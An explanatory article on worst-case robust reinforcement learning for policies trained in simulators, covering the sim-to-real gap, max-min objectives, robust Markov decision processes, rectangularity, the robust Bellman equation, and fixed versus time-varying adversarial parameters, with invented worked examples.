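# Worst-case robust reinforcement learning for policies trained in simulators

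## Training in a simulator for a real system that differs from it

Worst-case robust reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a controller in simulation when nobody knows exactly how the real system will behave. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The agent learns a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that maps what it observes, such as joint angles and velocities, to an action, such as a set of motor commands. Ordinary training uses one simulator with one set of physical constants, so the resulting policy suits those constants. The worst-case approach considers a collection of possible environments and looks for the policy that does best in the least favourable of them. Most of the experiments concern robots, but much of the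 mathematics was developed in operations research and applies equally to problems such as inventory control.

### Why train in a simulator at all

Trial and error on hardware is slow and damages equipment. A two-legged robot typically needs tens of millions of interactions before it walks stably. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) equates that with months of continuous operation, during which parts wear and someone has to stand by to reset the robot. In a simulator, falls do no damage and thousands of copies of the robot can train in parallel. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) trained walking policies for two commercial humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in 15 minutes on a single graphics card, and ran policies from this training on the real robots.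 Often the policy gets no further training after it leaves the simulator. *Push the Limit* (2026), a paper on a sprinting humanoid, moved its policies to the physical robot without fine-tuning them there.

The simulator therefore has to stand in for the robot, but it never matches it exactly. Any difference between its dynamics and those of the real system is model misspecification, which roboticists more loosely call the reality gap or the sim-to-real gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from the performance gap, which is the difference between a given policy's scores in simulation and in reality. A policy that tolerates differences in dynamics can transfer well even from a mediocre simulator, so one can reduce the performance gap without first closing the reality gap.

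### Where simulators go wrong

Contact probably causes the worst simulator errors. When a foot lands or a gripper closes, real materials deform, friction varies with sliding speed, and the surfaces alternate between sticking and slipping. Simulators replace all this with point contacts and simplified friction laws because they have to run fast. Other errors come from wrong constants in equations that may otherwise be adequate. Friction coefficients, masses and inertias are hard to measure precisely. Bao and colleagues note that on a walking robot, which has long chains of links and no fixed base, small mistakes in mass distribution distort the torques needed for balance.

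Many simulators also treat a motor as a perfect source of torque that delivers the commanded amount instantly. Real motors have friction, limits on their output, and backlash (play between the gear teeth). In *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a single joint. Under its factory controller, the joint strayed from the simulated trajectory by an average of 0.049 radians, nearly three degrees. Real motors also respond late. A policy trained without delay tends to be too aggressive or badly timed, and it can become unstable on the real machine.

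These quantities also change over time. Gears wear, parts heat up, and a draining battery lowers the maximum torque a joint can deliver, so a simulator that once matched the robot may stop matching it.

*Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually clear example of a policy failing because its training left out one physical quantity. The robot, Lenovo's six-legged Saturn Lite, weighs 32 kg and has waterproof seals in its joints. The team trained a walking policy while varying the usual quantities, including joint inertia, damping and motor strength, but omitted static friction, the resistance a joint must overcome before it moves. The policy worked well in a second simulator, but the real robot could walk only backward and fell when commanded forward. The team then measured static friction in one of the leg motors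 and found it was about nine times that of the Go1, a widely used four-legged robot. Removing the sealing rings reduced it by 70%. When the team added static friction to the training, over a deliberately wide range, the robot walked steadily and climbed stairs.

A policy can fail even when it is moved from one simulator to another. In *PolySim* (2025), a motion-tracking policy trained in the simulator IsaacGym succeeded every time in a second simulator, Genesis, but only 10% of the time in a third, MuJoCo. All three are designed to model the same physics accurately, and the training had already varied the physical parameters.

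Optimising a policy in a simulator overestimates the chosen policy's performance on average, even if the simulator's errors are as likely to raise a policy's score as to lower it. Training compares many candidate policies and keeps the one with the highest simulated score, and a high score comes partly from merit and partly from errors that raised it. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimization bias. They prove that when training uses a finite sample of simulator settings, the expected value of the best sampled score is never less than the best expected score. Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer's curse. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, add that in a problem with many steps the mistaken belief persists through the whole planning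 period, so the result falls further short of the estimate than it would for a single decision.

### The vocabulary

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, regardless of earlier states and actions.

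The return is the discounted sum of the rewards collected in an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is weighted by about 0.37. Because each step involves chance, training aims to maximize the expected return. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), the value function gives the expected return from each starting state under a given policy and transition probabilities.

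Many of the algorithms train two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the expected return from taking a given action in a given state. Each update shifts the actor towards actions with higher estimated returns.

*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) uses two more symbols to describe misspecification. The uncertainty parameter ω represents one or more adjustable quantities in the simulator, such as a friction coefficient or a mass, whose real values are unknown. The uncertainty set Ω contains every value of ω that training has to account for. The nominal model is the simulator at its default or best-estimate setting. Tanabe and colleagues give the example of a factory that makes robot arms. Each arm differs slightly from the next, but one controller has to work for all of them, so no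 single ω is right.

### The average and the worst case

J_ω(π) is the expected return of policy π when the simulator runs at setting ω. Training on the nominal model maximises J_ω(π) at one setting and ignores the others. There are two obvious ways to take the other settings into account.

The average objective puts a probability distribution over Ω and maximises the mean:

max over π of E_ω[ J_ω(π) ]

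Domain randomisation, which draws a fresh simulator setting at random during training, pursues this objective. The max-min objective uses no distribution:

max over π of min over ω in Ω of J_ω(π)

The inner minimum is the policy's worst-case return, and the outer maximum selects the policy with the highest worst-case return. We can picture an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the setting that gives it the lowest return.

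An invented example shows how far the two objectives can diverge. Three policies run at three levels of floor friction, with these expected returns:

| Policy | Low friction | Medium friction | High friction | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 | 110 | 76.7 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 65 | 65.0 | 60 |
| C | 45 | 85 | 90 | 73.3 | 45 |

If the three levels are equally likely, A has the best average. If the nominal model has medium friction, A is also the best policy on that model, but it does very badly on a slippery floor. B has the best worst case, 60, but gives up reward at the other levels. At medium friction it scores 70, while A scores 100. C is best on neither criterion, but many engineers would choose it because its average is 3.4 points below A's and its worst case is more than twice A's.

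The ranking by average depends on the probabilities of the friction levels. If low friction has probability p and the other two levels are equally likely, A has the highest average when p is below about 0.41, C when p is between about 0.41 and 0.57, and B when p is above about 0.57. Max-min is appealing because it does not require p, which is often unknown.

Max-min is, however, sensitive to the choice of Ω. If low friction is removed, the worst cases become 100 for A, 65 for B and 85 for C, so A wins under both objectives. Max-min requires deciding whether a slippery floor belongs in Ω instead of estimating how likely one is, and a single extreme member can determine the outcome.

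### What the max-min value guarantees

If the real system behaves exactly like the simulator at some setting ω* in Ω, then the expected real return of π, J_ω*(π), is at least the minimum of J_ω(π) over Ω, because a minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any member. *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (2015) bases its safety proof on this inequality. The inequality holds for every policy, including A, whose minimum return over Ω is 20. Max-min training selects the policy with the highest minimum.

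The floor applies to the expected return. A policy with an expected return of 60 might have a return of 120 in half its episodes and 0 in the other half, and the inequality would still hold.

So the max-min value is a lower bound on expected real return if the real system lies in Ω and training has found the minimum, but either condition can fail.

The real system lies outside Ω when no simulator setting reproduces its dynamics. *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that robust policies still break down in this situation. For Saturn Lite, no values of joint inertia and damping produce static friction, so the minimum return over those quantities would not have guaranteed a lower bound on the real robot's return, however pessimistic the ranges. When Ω is estimated from data, the real system is at best probably in it. *Beyond Confidence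 Regions* (2019) proves a lemma for the case where each state and action has its own set of candidate transition probabilities. If each set contains the true probabilities with probability at least 1 − δ/(SA), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, then the lower bound holds for all policies at once with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100 states, 5 actions and δ = 0.05, each of the 500 sets must contain the true probabilities with probability at least 99.99%, which tends to make the sets large and the lower bound low.

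The minimum can be hard to compute because, with neural networks, J can have many local minima as a function of ω. Tanabe and colleagues describe finding the worst one as intractable in general. An incomplete search can make a policy look more robust than it is, since the return at the ω where it stops is never below the true minimum. For example, a search over the three friction levels that never tried the lowest would give policy A a worst case of 100 and would then select A. Leaving low friction out of Ω leads to the same mistake. In practice, the returns are also estimates, from a critic or a limited number of episodes, which adds an error that can go in either direction.

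### Where the idea comes from

The principle predates reinforcement learning. In work published between 1939 and 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the decision whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule now known as maximin.

Control engineers developed a similar approach, H-infinity control. They treat the mismatch between the model and the real system as a disturbance, and design the controller to limit how much any disturbance can be amplified into an error. If the largest amplification factor is at most γ (not the discount factor), the system remains stable under any stable modelling error whose own amplification factor is below 1/γ.

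In operations research, Silver's MIT doctoral thesis, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (1963), studied decision processes with uncertain probabilities. Satia and Lave's *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (1973) gave a max-min algorithm for them, a variant of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Bagnell, Ng and Schneider's *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems* (2001) connected this work with H-infinity control.

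*Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits Morimoto and Doya (2005), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, with bringing the max-min formulation into reinforcement learning. Alongside the actor and the critic, their method trains a "disturber" to apply the most damaging push. In an earlier conference version of the paper, Morimoto and Doya tested the method on a simulated pendulum that the controller has to swing upright and hold. They trained with a weight of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01, then raised these to 3 kg and 0.3. The robust controller still got the pendulum up, but the standard one could not. On the original pendulum, however, the robust controller needed more swings than the standard one, a small loss of the same kind as policy B's at medium friction.

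The journal version appeared in 2005. That same year, Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui developed the operations-research approach into its modern form, the robust Markov decision process.

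## Robust Markov decision processes and the worst-case Bellman equation

A robust Markov decision process has the same states, actions, rewards and discount factor as an ordinary one, but it replaces the single transition model with a set of candidate models. The objective is again max-min, but Ω now contains tables of transition probabilities instead of friction coefficients and masses.

Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005, *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*) used the model to address statistical errors in transition probabilities estimated from past records. These estimates are often poor, and the best policy can be very sensitive to them.

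In this general form the problem is intractable, even when the policy is fixed and only its worst-case return must be computed. Grand-Clément shows this by adapting a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors. In the proof, an adversary moves an agent with no choices among n towns joined by one-way roads. Each visit to the home town earns a reward of 1, so the adversary tries to keep the agent away from home. The candidate models may only use existing roads, and the probabilities on the roads into each town must add up to 1. The average time between visits home therefore cannot exceed n steps, so the return is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ). The adversary can reach this minimum only if some route visits every town exactly once before returning home. Deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time.

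The difficulty comes from the constraint on arrivals, which links the adversary's choice in one town to its choices in all the others.

### Rectangularity

Rectangularity removes such links. It comes in two strengths.

A set Ω is rectangular by state and action (sa-rectangular) if it is a product of sets Ω(s, a), one for each state-action pair. Each Ω(s, a) contains candidate distributions over the next state. The adversary chooses one distribution from each set, and its choice for one pair does not restrict its choices for the others. The name comes from geometry, because in a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, the range of y is the same for every x.

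A set Ω is rectangular by state alone (s-rectangular) if it is a product of sets Ω(s), one for each state. Each element of Ω(s) specifies one next-state distribution per action. The adversary still chooses independently in different states, but the distributions for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. Suppose that in some state the action "left" leads to safety with probability p and "right" with probability 1 − p, where p is unknown. An s-rectangular set can require the same p for both actions. An sa-rectangular set would let the adversary use p = 0 for "left" and p = 1 for "right", so that both fail. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular, but some s-rectangular sets are not sa-rectangular.

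Ω has the weaker property, s-rectangularity, exactly when every model that copies one member of Ω in some states and another member in the rest also belongs to Ω. If the models in Ω differ in a friction coefficient shared by all states, Ω is not s-rectangular, because a combined model could have an icy floor in one state and a rough floor in the next.

### Deriving the equation

In an ordinary Markov decision process nobody has to compare whole policies. The optimal value function satisfies the Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

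v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

The sum runs over next states s′. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, an earlier version of the 2005 article, derived the robust counterpart by splitting the adversary's choice into the current step and everything afterwards. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s. The adversary has to pick a distribution p from Ω(s, a) for this step, and distributions for all later steps. Under sa-rectangularity the current pick leaves the later ones unrestricted. The adversary can therefore minimise what follows each possible s′ separately, and the result of that minimisation is, by definition, the worst-case value v(s′). Only the choice of p is left:

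v(s) = max over a of min over p in Ω(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

This is the robust Bellman equation. In its derivation, the adversary can pick a new distribution each time the agent returns to the same state and action. Iyengar proves that this does not help the adversary against a policy that follows the same rule at every visit, so for such policies the equation also gives the worst case over transition models that stay fixed over time.

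In an invented one-step example, three next states have values 10, 6 and 0, and we ignore the immediate reward and the discount. Action a has nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the adversary may move 0.1 of probability from one state to another. Action b's probabilities are estimated from better data, so the adversary may move only 0.02.

| Action | Nominal probabilities | Nominal value | Budget | Worst-case probabilities | Worst-case value |
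|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.10 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 6.4 |
| b | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 6.8 | 0.02 | 0.18, 0.8, 0.02 | 6.6 |

Action a has the higher value under the ordinary Bellman equation, but b has the higher value under the robust one because the two actions have different budgets. If both had a budget of 0.1, the value of b would fall to 5.8 and a would still be better. A common budget of this kind lowers the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, provided each action gives the best next state a probability at least as large as the budget.

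### Robust value iteration

The robust Bellman equation has v on both sides. We can solve it by starting from a guess for v, computing the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the next guess. This works because the operation T that turns one guess into the next is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together.

If two guesses v and w differ by at most d at every state, then for any action and distribution p, the sums Σ p(s′)[r + γv(s′)] and Σ p(s′)[r + γw(s′)] differ by at most γd, because the rewards are the same and the probabilities add up to 1. The minima over p also differ by at most γd, since if every number in one list is within γd of its partner in another, so are the two minima. The same holds for the maxima over actions, so Tv and Tw differ by at most γd at every state. Therefore the equation has exactly one solution v*, and each round leaves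 an error at most γ times the previous one.

The whole algorithm, robust value iteration, is short:

1. Set v(s) to any starting value, such as zero, for every state.
2. For every state and action, find the distribution in Ω(s, a) that minimises the expected value of r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′).
3. For every state, take the largest of these minima over the actions as the new v(s).
4. If no entry of v would change by more than ε(1 − γ) in another round, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.
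5. In each state, choose the action that attains the maximum.

When the algorithm stops, every entry of v is within ε of v*. Grand-Clément shows that the resulting policy's worst-case return from any starting state is then within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the best possible. With γ = 0.99 this bound is 198ε, so ε should be small when the horizon is long.

Another invented example, with two states, shows the rounds. A machine earns a reward of 1 per step while it works and 0 while it is broken. In the nominal model, it breaks with probability 0.1 per step, and a repair succeeds with probability 0.5. The adversary may move 0.1 of probability in each state, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent has no actions to choose from, so the example shows only the adversary's choices.

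| Round | Working | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 2.30 | 0.81 |
| Limit | 7.19 | 5.63 |
| Limit without adversary | 8.59 | 7.03 |

In the first round both states have value zero, so the adversary's choice of probabilities has no effect. From the second round on, the adversary raises the breakdown probability to 0.2 and lowers the repair probability to 0.4. The contraction argument guarantees an error below 0.01 after 63 rounds.

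For an s-rectangular set, the agent may have to randomise, so steps 2 and 3 merge into a single max-min problem for each state, with the maximum over action probabilities and the minimum over tables in Ω(s). The contraction argument still applies.

The algorithm converges even when Ω is not rectangular, but the result can be far too pessimistic. T minimises in each state separately, so the algorithm solves the problem for the smallest s-rectangular set that contains Ω. Grand-Clément shows that if Ω is closed and convex, the solution of the robust Bellman equation matches the best worst-case return for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions if and only if Ω is s-rectangular. Some non-rectangular sets remain tractable in particular problems, for instance when the reward does not depend on the next state.

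### Computing the inner minimum

Step 2 requires a separate minimisation for every state and action in every round, so the method is practical only if each minimisation takes little computation. Most authors define Ω(s, a) as a ball of all distributions within some distance of a nominal distribution p₀. The adversary minimises the expectation of x(s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′).

The total-variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one into the other, which equals half the sum of their absolute differences. In a total-variation ball of radius ρ, the adversary moves probability from the next state with the highest x to the state with the lowest x. If the best state runs out before the adversary has moved ρ, it continues with the second best. This is what happened to actions a and b above. Finding the worst case only requires sorting the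 values, which takes on the order of n log n operations for n states.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures distance differently:

D(p‖p₀) = Σ p(s′) log [ p(s′) / p₀(s′) ]

It is zero when the distributions agree, and it grows quickly when p gives weight to outcomes that are rare under p₀. To minimise the expectation of x subject to D(p‖p₀) ≤ κ, attach a price β to each unit of divergence and minimise the sum of the expectation and the cost. For a fixed price, calculus gives the solution directly: p(s′) is proportional to p₀(s′) exp(−x(s′)/β). The adversary tilts the nominal distribution towards bad outcomes, and tilts it further if the price is low. Substituting this back leaves a problem with β as its only unknown:

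worst-case value = max over β ≥ 0 of { −βκ − β log Σ p₀(s′) exp(−x(s′)/β) }

The expression in braces is concave in β, so bisection can find its maximum. This replaces the minimisation over n probabilities with a search over the single variable β.

For action a, a radius of κ = 0.05 gives β ≈ 10.8 and a worst-case value of about 6.37. The worst-case distribution is roughly 0.376, 0.435 and 0.189. Unlike the total-variation adversary, this adversary also raises the probability of the middle state. With three next states, a radius of 0.05 corresponds to a 95% confidence region based on about 60 observations, according to the large-sample formula in Iyengar.

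The two balls differ more sharply for action b, whose nominal probability of reaching the worst state is zero. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite if p gives any weight to an outcome that p₀ rules out, so the value of b cannot fall below 6, however large κ is. The total-variation adversary is not restricted in this way and moves 0.02 of probability to the state worth 0. An engineer who worries about events missing from the data needs the total-variation ball, or at least a nominal model that gives every conceivable outcome some probability.

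Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, concluded that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost", because bisection adds only a logarithmic factor. Iyengar's timings are somewhat less favorable. They use a third kind of ball, based on squared differences, on random problems with ten actions per state. Robust and ordinary value iteration needed about the same number of rounds, just over 150. The robust version took a little under twice as long at 500 states (8.8 seconds against 4.7) and nearly five times as long at 2,000 states (650 seconds against 136). That slowdown is noticeable, though still within the logarithmic factor.

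Iyengar also compared the robust policy with the ordinary one on random problems in which the agent decides when to stop a process and collect a reward. With 95% confidence regions, the robust policy lost about 15% of the return on the nominal model, but its worst-case return was more than two and a half times that of the ordinary policy. Iyengar suggests that the two policies differ in only a few critical states. The results come from three simulation runs on artificial problems, and Iyengar calls them preliminary.

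### When the best policy has to randomise

Under sa-rectangularity, the agent never needs to randomise. Suppose it takes each action a with probability π(a). The adversary minimises each action's value separately, so the worst-case value of the mixture is the π(a)-weighted average of the actions' worst-case values. This average cannot exceed the largest of those values, so the agent does at least as well by always taking the action with the highest worst-case value.

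This argument no longer holds under s-rectangularity, where the adversary makes a single choice that covers all the actions in a state. In the earlier example, "left" reaches safety with probability p and "right" with probability 1 − p, where p can be anything between 0 and 1. If the agent always goes left, the adversary sets p = 0 and the agent never reaches safety. If it always goes right, the adversary sets p = 1, with the same result. If it tosses a fair coin, it reaches safety half the time whatever p is. The coin helps because the adversary knows the policy but must fix p before seeing the toss.

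The optimal probabilities can be irrational. In a two-state example from Grand-Clément with γ = 1/2, the optimal policy takes one of two actions with probability √3 − 1, about 0.73. The number of actions the agent has to mix in a state is at most one more than the number of independent quantities the adversary controls there. Randomising can also be hard to justify in practice. Grand-Clément mentions medical treatment, where a doctor would have to explain why the therapy was chosen at random.

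The agent may need memory if Ω(s) is not convex, that is, if a mixture of two of its members may lie outside it. Suppose that from a start state one action leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, after which the agent returns to the start. The adversary permanently fixes which action is the good one before the agent starts. Without memory, the best the agent can do is toss a coin every time, which gives a return of 2.37 with γ = 0.9. With memory, it can toss a coin once, learn from the outcome which action is good, and pick that action from then on, for a return of 4.29. If the adversary could also make each action lead to either state with probability 1/2, the first outcome would reveal nothing and memory would not help.

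In *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2025) worked through 36 cases, which differ in the type of rectangularity, in convexity, in whether the agent may randomise, and in how much of the past the agent and the adversary can each use. The robust Bellman equation holds in every case with an sa-rectangular set, and in every case with a convex s-rectangular set and an agent that may randomise. In the cases where it fails, the agent can learn something about the adversary by watching what happens.

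### Robustness as regularisation

The formulas for the inner minimum have a second use. In the total-variation ball, provided the action gives the best next state a probability of at least ρ, the worst-case value is

Σ p₀(s′) x(s′) − ρ (x_max − x_min)

where x_max and x_min are the highest and lowest values of x over all states. The adversary has disappeared, and in its place is a penalty on the nominal expectation. For the ball based on squared differences the penalty is proportional to the standard deviation of x, as long as the ball is small enough that no probability would turn negative. Adding a penalty of this sort to an objective is called regularisation, and it suggests that one could train on the nominal model alone, with an ordinary algorithm and one extra term.

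*Twice Regularized MDPs and the Equivalence Between Robustness and Regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) develops the idea that guarding against an uncertain model is equivalent to regularization. The easiest case is uncertain rewards. If an adversary can change the rewards of the actions in a state by any vector of Euclidean length at most ε, the most damaging vector points directly against the policy's vector of action probabilities. It reduces the expected reward by ε times the length of that probability vector. This length is 1 for a deterministic policy and 1/√k for a policy that spreads its choices evenly over k actions, so guarding against reward errors amounts to a preference for randomness. When the transitions are uncertain too, there is a second penalty, which depends on the value function.

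Some widely used algorithms already contain a penalty of this kind. Soft actor-critic, a standard method for continuous control, adds a bonus for the policy's entropy (roughly, its unpredictability). *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) analyses such methods. To see the connection to uncertain rewards, suppose there are k actions and an adversary chooses a distribution u over them, which changes the reward of action a by −α log(k u(a)). A uniform u changes nothing, while concentrating u on one action lowers that action's reward and raises the others'. The adversary reduces the agent's expected reward most by setting u equal to the policy. The reduction is then α times the gap between the maximum possible entropy and the policy's entropy, so subtracting it is equivalent to adding the entropy bonus, up to a constant. For uncertain transitions,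 the paper proves a weaker result, that with a suitably modified reward the entropy objective is a lower bound on a robust objective.

The result covers only some robust RL problems, as the word "some" in their title indicates. The coefficient α determines which errors the entropy bonus guards against, and these may have little to do with the errors in mass and friction that concern an engineer.

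A more basic problem is that most simulators of physical systems are nearly deterministic, producing one next state for a given state and action. If the robot's torso is made heavier, the simulator produces a slightly different next state, to which the nominal model gives probability zero. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models is then infinite, so no KL ball of finite radius around the nominal model contains the heavier robot's model. The total-variation distance between them is 1, the largest possible, so a total-variation ball with ρ below 1 does not contain it either. That ball does contain models that behave nominally most of the time and occasionally jump to a terrible state. A penalty derived from it therefore prepares the policy for rare accidents rather than for the small error that a wrong mass causes at every step.

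Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) present *RRLS*, a benchmark suite for robust reinforcement learning. They consider methods that train only on the nominal model better founded mathematically but weaker in performance, because these methods are never trained on transitions from the rest of the uncertainty set, and say they generally do not scale to complex benchmarks. The suite does not test these claims directly, because it implements only methods that sample from the whole set.

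### Learning from a fixed dataset

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu et al., 2022) introduced robust fitted Q-iteration, which, unlike robust value iteration, does not need the nominal probabilities or a table with an entry for every state. It works from a fixed dataset of recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Ordinary fitted Q-iteration trains a critic Q(s, a) to match r + γV(s′) on the recorded steps, where V(s′) is the critic's previous estimate for the best action in s′, then repeats this with the new estimates.

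The robust version has to find the worst distribution in a ball, although every recorded step comes from the nominal model. Duality solves this problem. For a total-variation ball, the worst-case expectation of V equals

max over η of { Σ p₀(s′) min(V(s′), η) − ρ (η − V_min) }

where V_min is the lowest value of any state. The number η acts as a cap on good outcomes. For action a in the earlier example the best cap is η = 10, which gives 7.4 − 0.1 × 10 = 6.4, as before. Apart from V_min, the expression involves only an expectation under p₀, and an average over recorded steps can estimate that. Panaganti and colleagues deal with V_min by assuming a failure state, such as a robot lying on the floor, in which the agent collects nothing for ever. With non-negative rewards V_min is then zero.

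The best cap differs from one state and action to the next, and solving for each of them separately would be hopeless in a large problem. So the method trains a second network g(s, a) to predict it. Each round has two parts. The algorithm first adjusts g to maximise the average of min(V(s′), g(s, a)) − ρ g(s, a) over the dataset. Then it fits Q(s, a) to the target

r + γ [ min(V(s′), g(s, a)) − ρ g(s, a) ]

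When ρ = 0, the cap is too high to have any effect, and the method reduces to ordinary fitted Q-iteration. The method needs more recorded steps as the problem grows, and those steps must cover the states and actions that a good robust policy would use. A dataset from a cautious operator who never let the robot stumble contains no examples of how to recover, and increasing ρ does not add any.

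## Simulator parameters that stay fixed and parameters that change at every step

A robot's mass affects every state at once and rarely changes during an episode. The robust Bellman equation leaves out both facts. It takes a separate minimum in every state, so an adversary who controls the mass can make the robot heavy while it lifts a foot and light a moment later.

### Two models of one parameter

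In the fixed-parameter model, which papers also call static or stationary, the adversary picks one value of ω before the episode and keeps it to the end:

max over π of min over ω in Ω of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

In the time-varying, or dynamic, model it picks a value for every step:

max over π of min over ω₀, ω₁, ω₂, … in Ω of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The time-varying adversary can choose a constant sequence of parameters, so no policy has a higher worst-case return in the time-varying model than in the fixed one. If the real parameter is constant, the time-varying worst case is still a valid lower bound on the return, but it can be so low that ranking policies by it gives the wrong order.

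With a simulator parameter in place of a table of probabilities, the robust Bellman equation becomes

v(s) = max over a of min over ω in Ω of Σ P_ω(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

The minimum is inside the recursion, so the adversary chooses ω again at each step. In *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) give the example of a pendulum whose mass and rod length are uncertain. At every step, the adversary may pick a mass and a length unrelated to the previous ones. Zouitine and colleagues say that the main deep-learning methods for robust control also allow this.

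Wang and colleagues recommend a constant adversary when the real system is itself a Markov decision process with the same states and actions as the simulator, and only its probabilities are unknown. An adversary that changes over time is a better model when the real system has variables that the simulator omits and the policy cannot observe (motor temperature might be one), because the system's behaviour will then seem to depend on the past.

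### A route that depends on the wind

Suppose an agent chooses between two routes. Route A passes through two states. It gives a reward of 1 in the first state only if the wind blows left, and a reward of 1 in the second only if the wind blows right. Route B gives a total reward of 0.5 regardless of the wind. We ignore discounting.

| Wind in the first state | Wind in the second state | Route A | Route B |
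|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0.5 |
| Left | Right | 2 | 0.5 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0.5 |

If the wind is constant, only the first two rows can occur, and Route A guarantees 1. If the wind may change at each step, Route A guarantees 0.

The robust Bellman equation computes values backwards from the end of each route. In the second state of Route A the worst wind is left, so that state is worth 0. In the first state the worst wind is right, so the reward there is also 0, and adding the value of the second state leaves the total at 0. At the start the agent compares 0 with 0.5 and takes Route B, which under a constant wind earns half of what Route A would have earned. The loss can be much larger. If Route A has 100 states, and half of them give a reward of 1 under each wind, it guarantees 50 under a constant wind, but the agent still takes Route B for 0.5.

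The gap between the worst-case returns for fixed and changing parameters can remain when transitions are random. In a two-state example from Grand-Clément, the agent has no choices and receives a reward of 1 whenever it stays in the same state. The adversary controls λ, the probability that the next state is the first one, regardless of the current state. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a constant λ, the return is at least 4.99, because no constant λ prevents the agent from sometimes staying in the same state. If λ can change at every step, the adversary can alternate it between 0 and 1 so that the agent always switches states and its return is 0.

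### When the two models agree

A memoryless policy applies the same rule at every visit to a state. Iyengar's Lemma 3.3, on repeated visits, implies that under rectangularity such a policy has the same worst-case value whether the simulator parameters stay fixed or change at every step. Once the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose actions are the distributions it may choose. That process always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so the adversary can do as much damage by keeping the same distribution for each state as by changing it between visits.

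Grand-Clément also shows that when Ω is not rectangular and the adversary may choose separately in each state at each step, a memoryless policy's worst case equals its fixed-parameter worst case over the smallest rectangular set that contains Ω. In the route example, that larger set contains a wind that always blows right in the first state and left in the second. The agent visits each state once, so a wind that varies from place to place does the same harm as one that varies over time. Designers who find rectangular sets too pessimistic therefore have the same objection as designers who object to a mass that changes every step.

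The agreement can fail if the agent has memory. In the earlier example where one of two actions leads to the good state, memory raised the guaranteed return from 2.37 to 4.29 because the adversary had to decide once which action was good. The uncertainty set in that example is rectangular by state but not convex. If the adversary may swap the two actions at every visit, memory doesn't help and the guaranteed return is 2.37 again.

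An intermediate adversary chooses one model for all states at each step before seeing the current state, so it must act on its beliefs about where the agent is. When Ω is not rectangular, the agent may then do better by varying its rule over time. In a four-state example, the best constant rule guarantees 0.3, while a policy that uses different action probabilities at the first step guarantees 0.3125.

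### Why the fixed-parameter problem is hard

Solving the fixed-parameter problem directly, the obvious remedy, can be computationally hard. The Hamiltonian cycle proof showed that even finding a given policy's worst case can be NP-hard. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that finding the best policy is strongly NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, as Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) report in *Robust Markov Decision Process*. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even if all the numbers in it are small.

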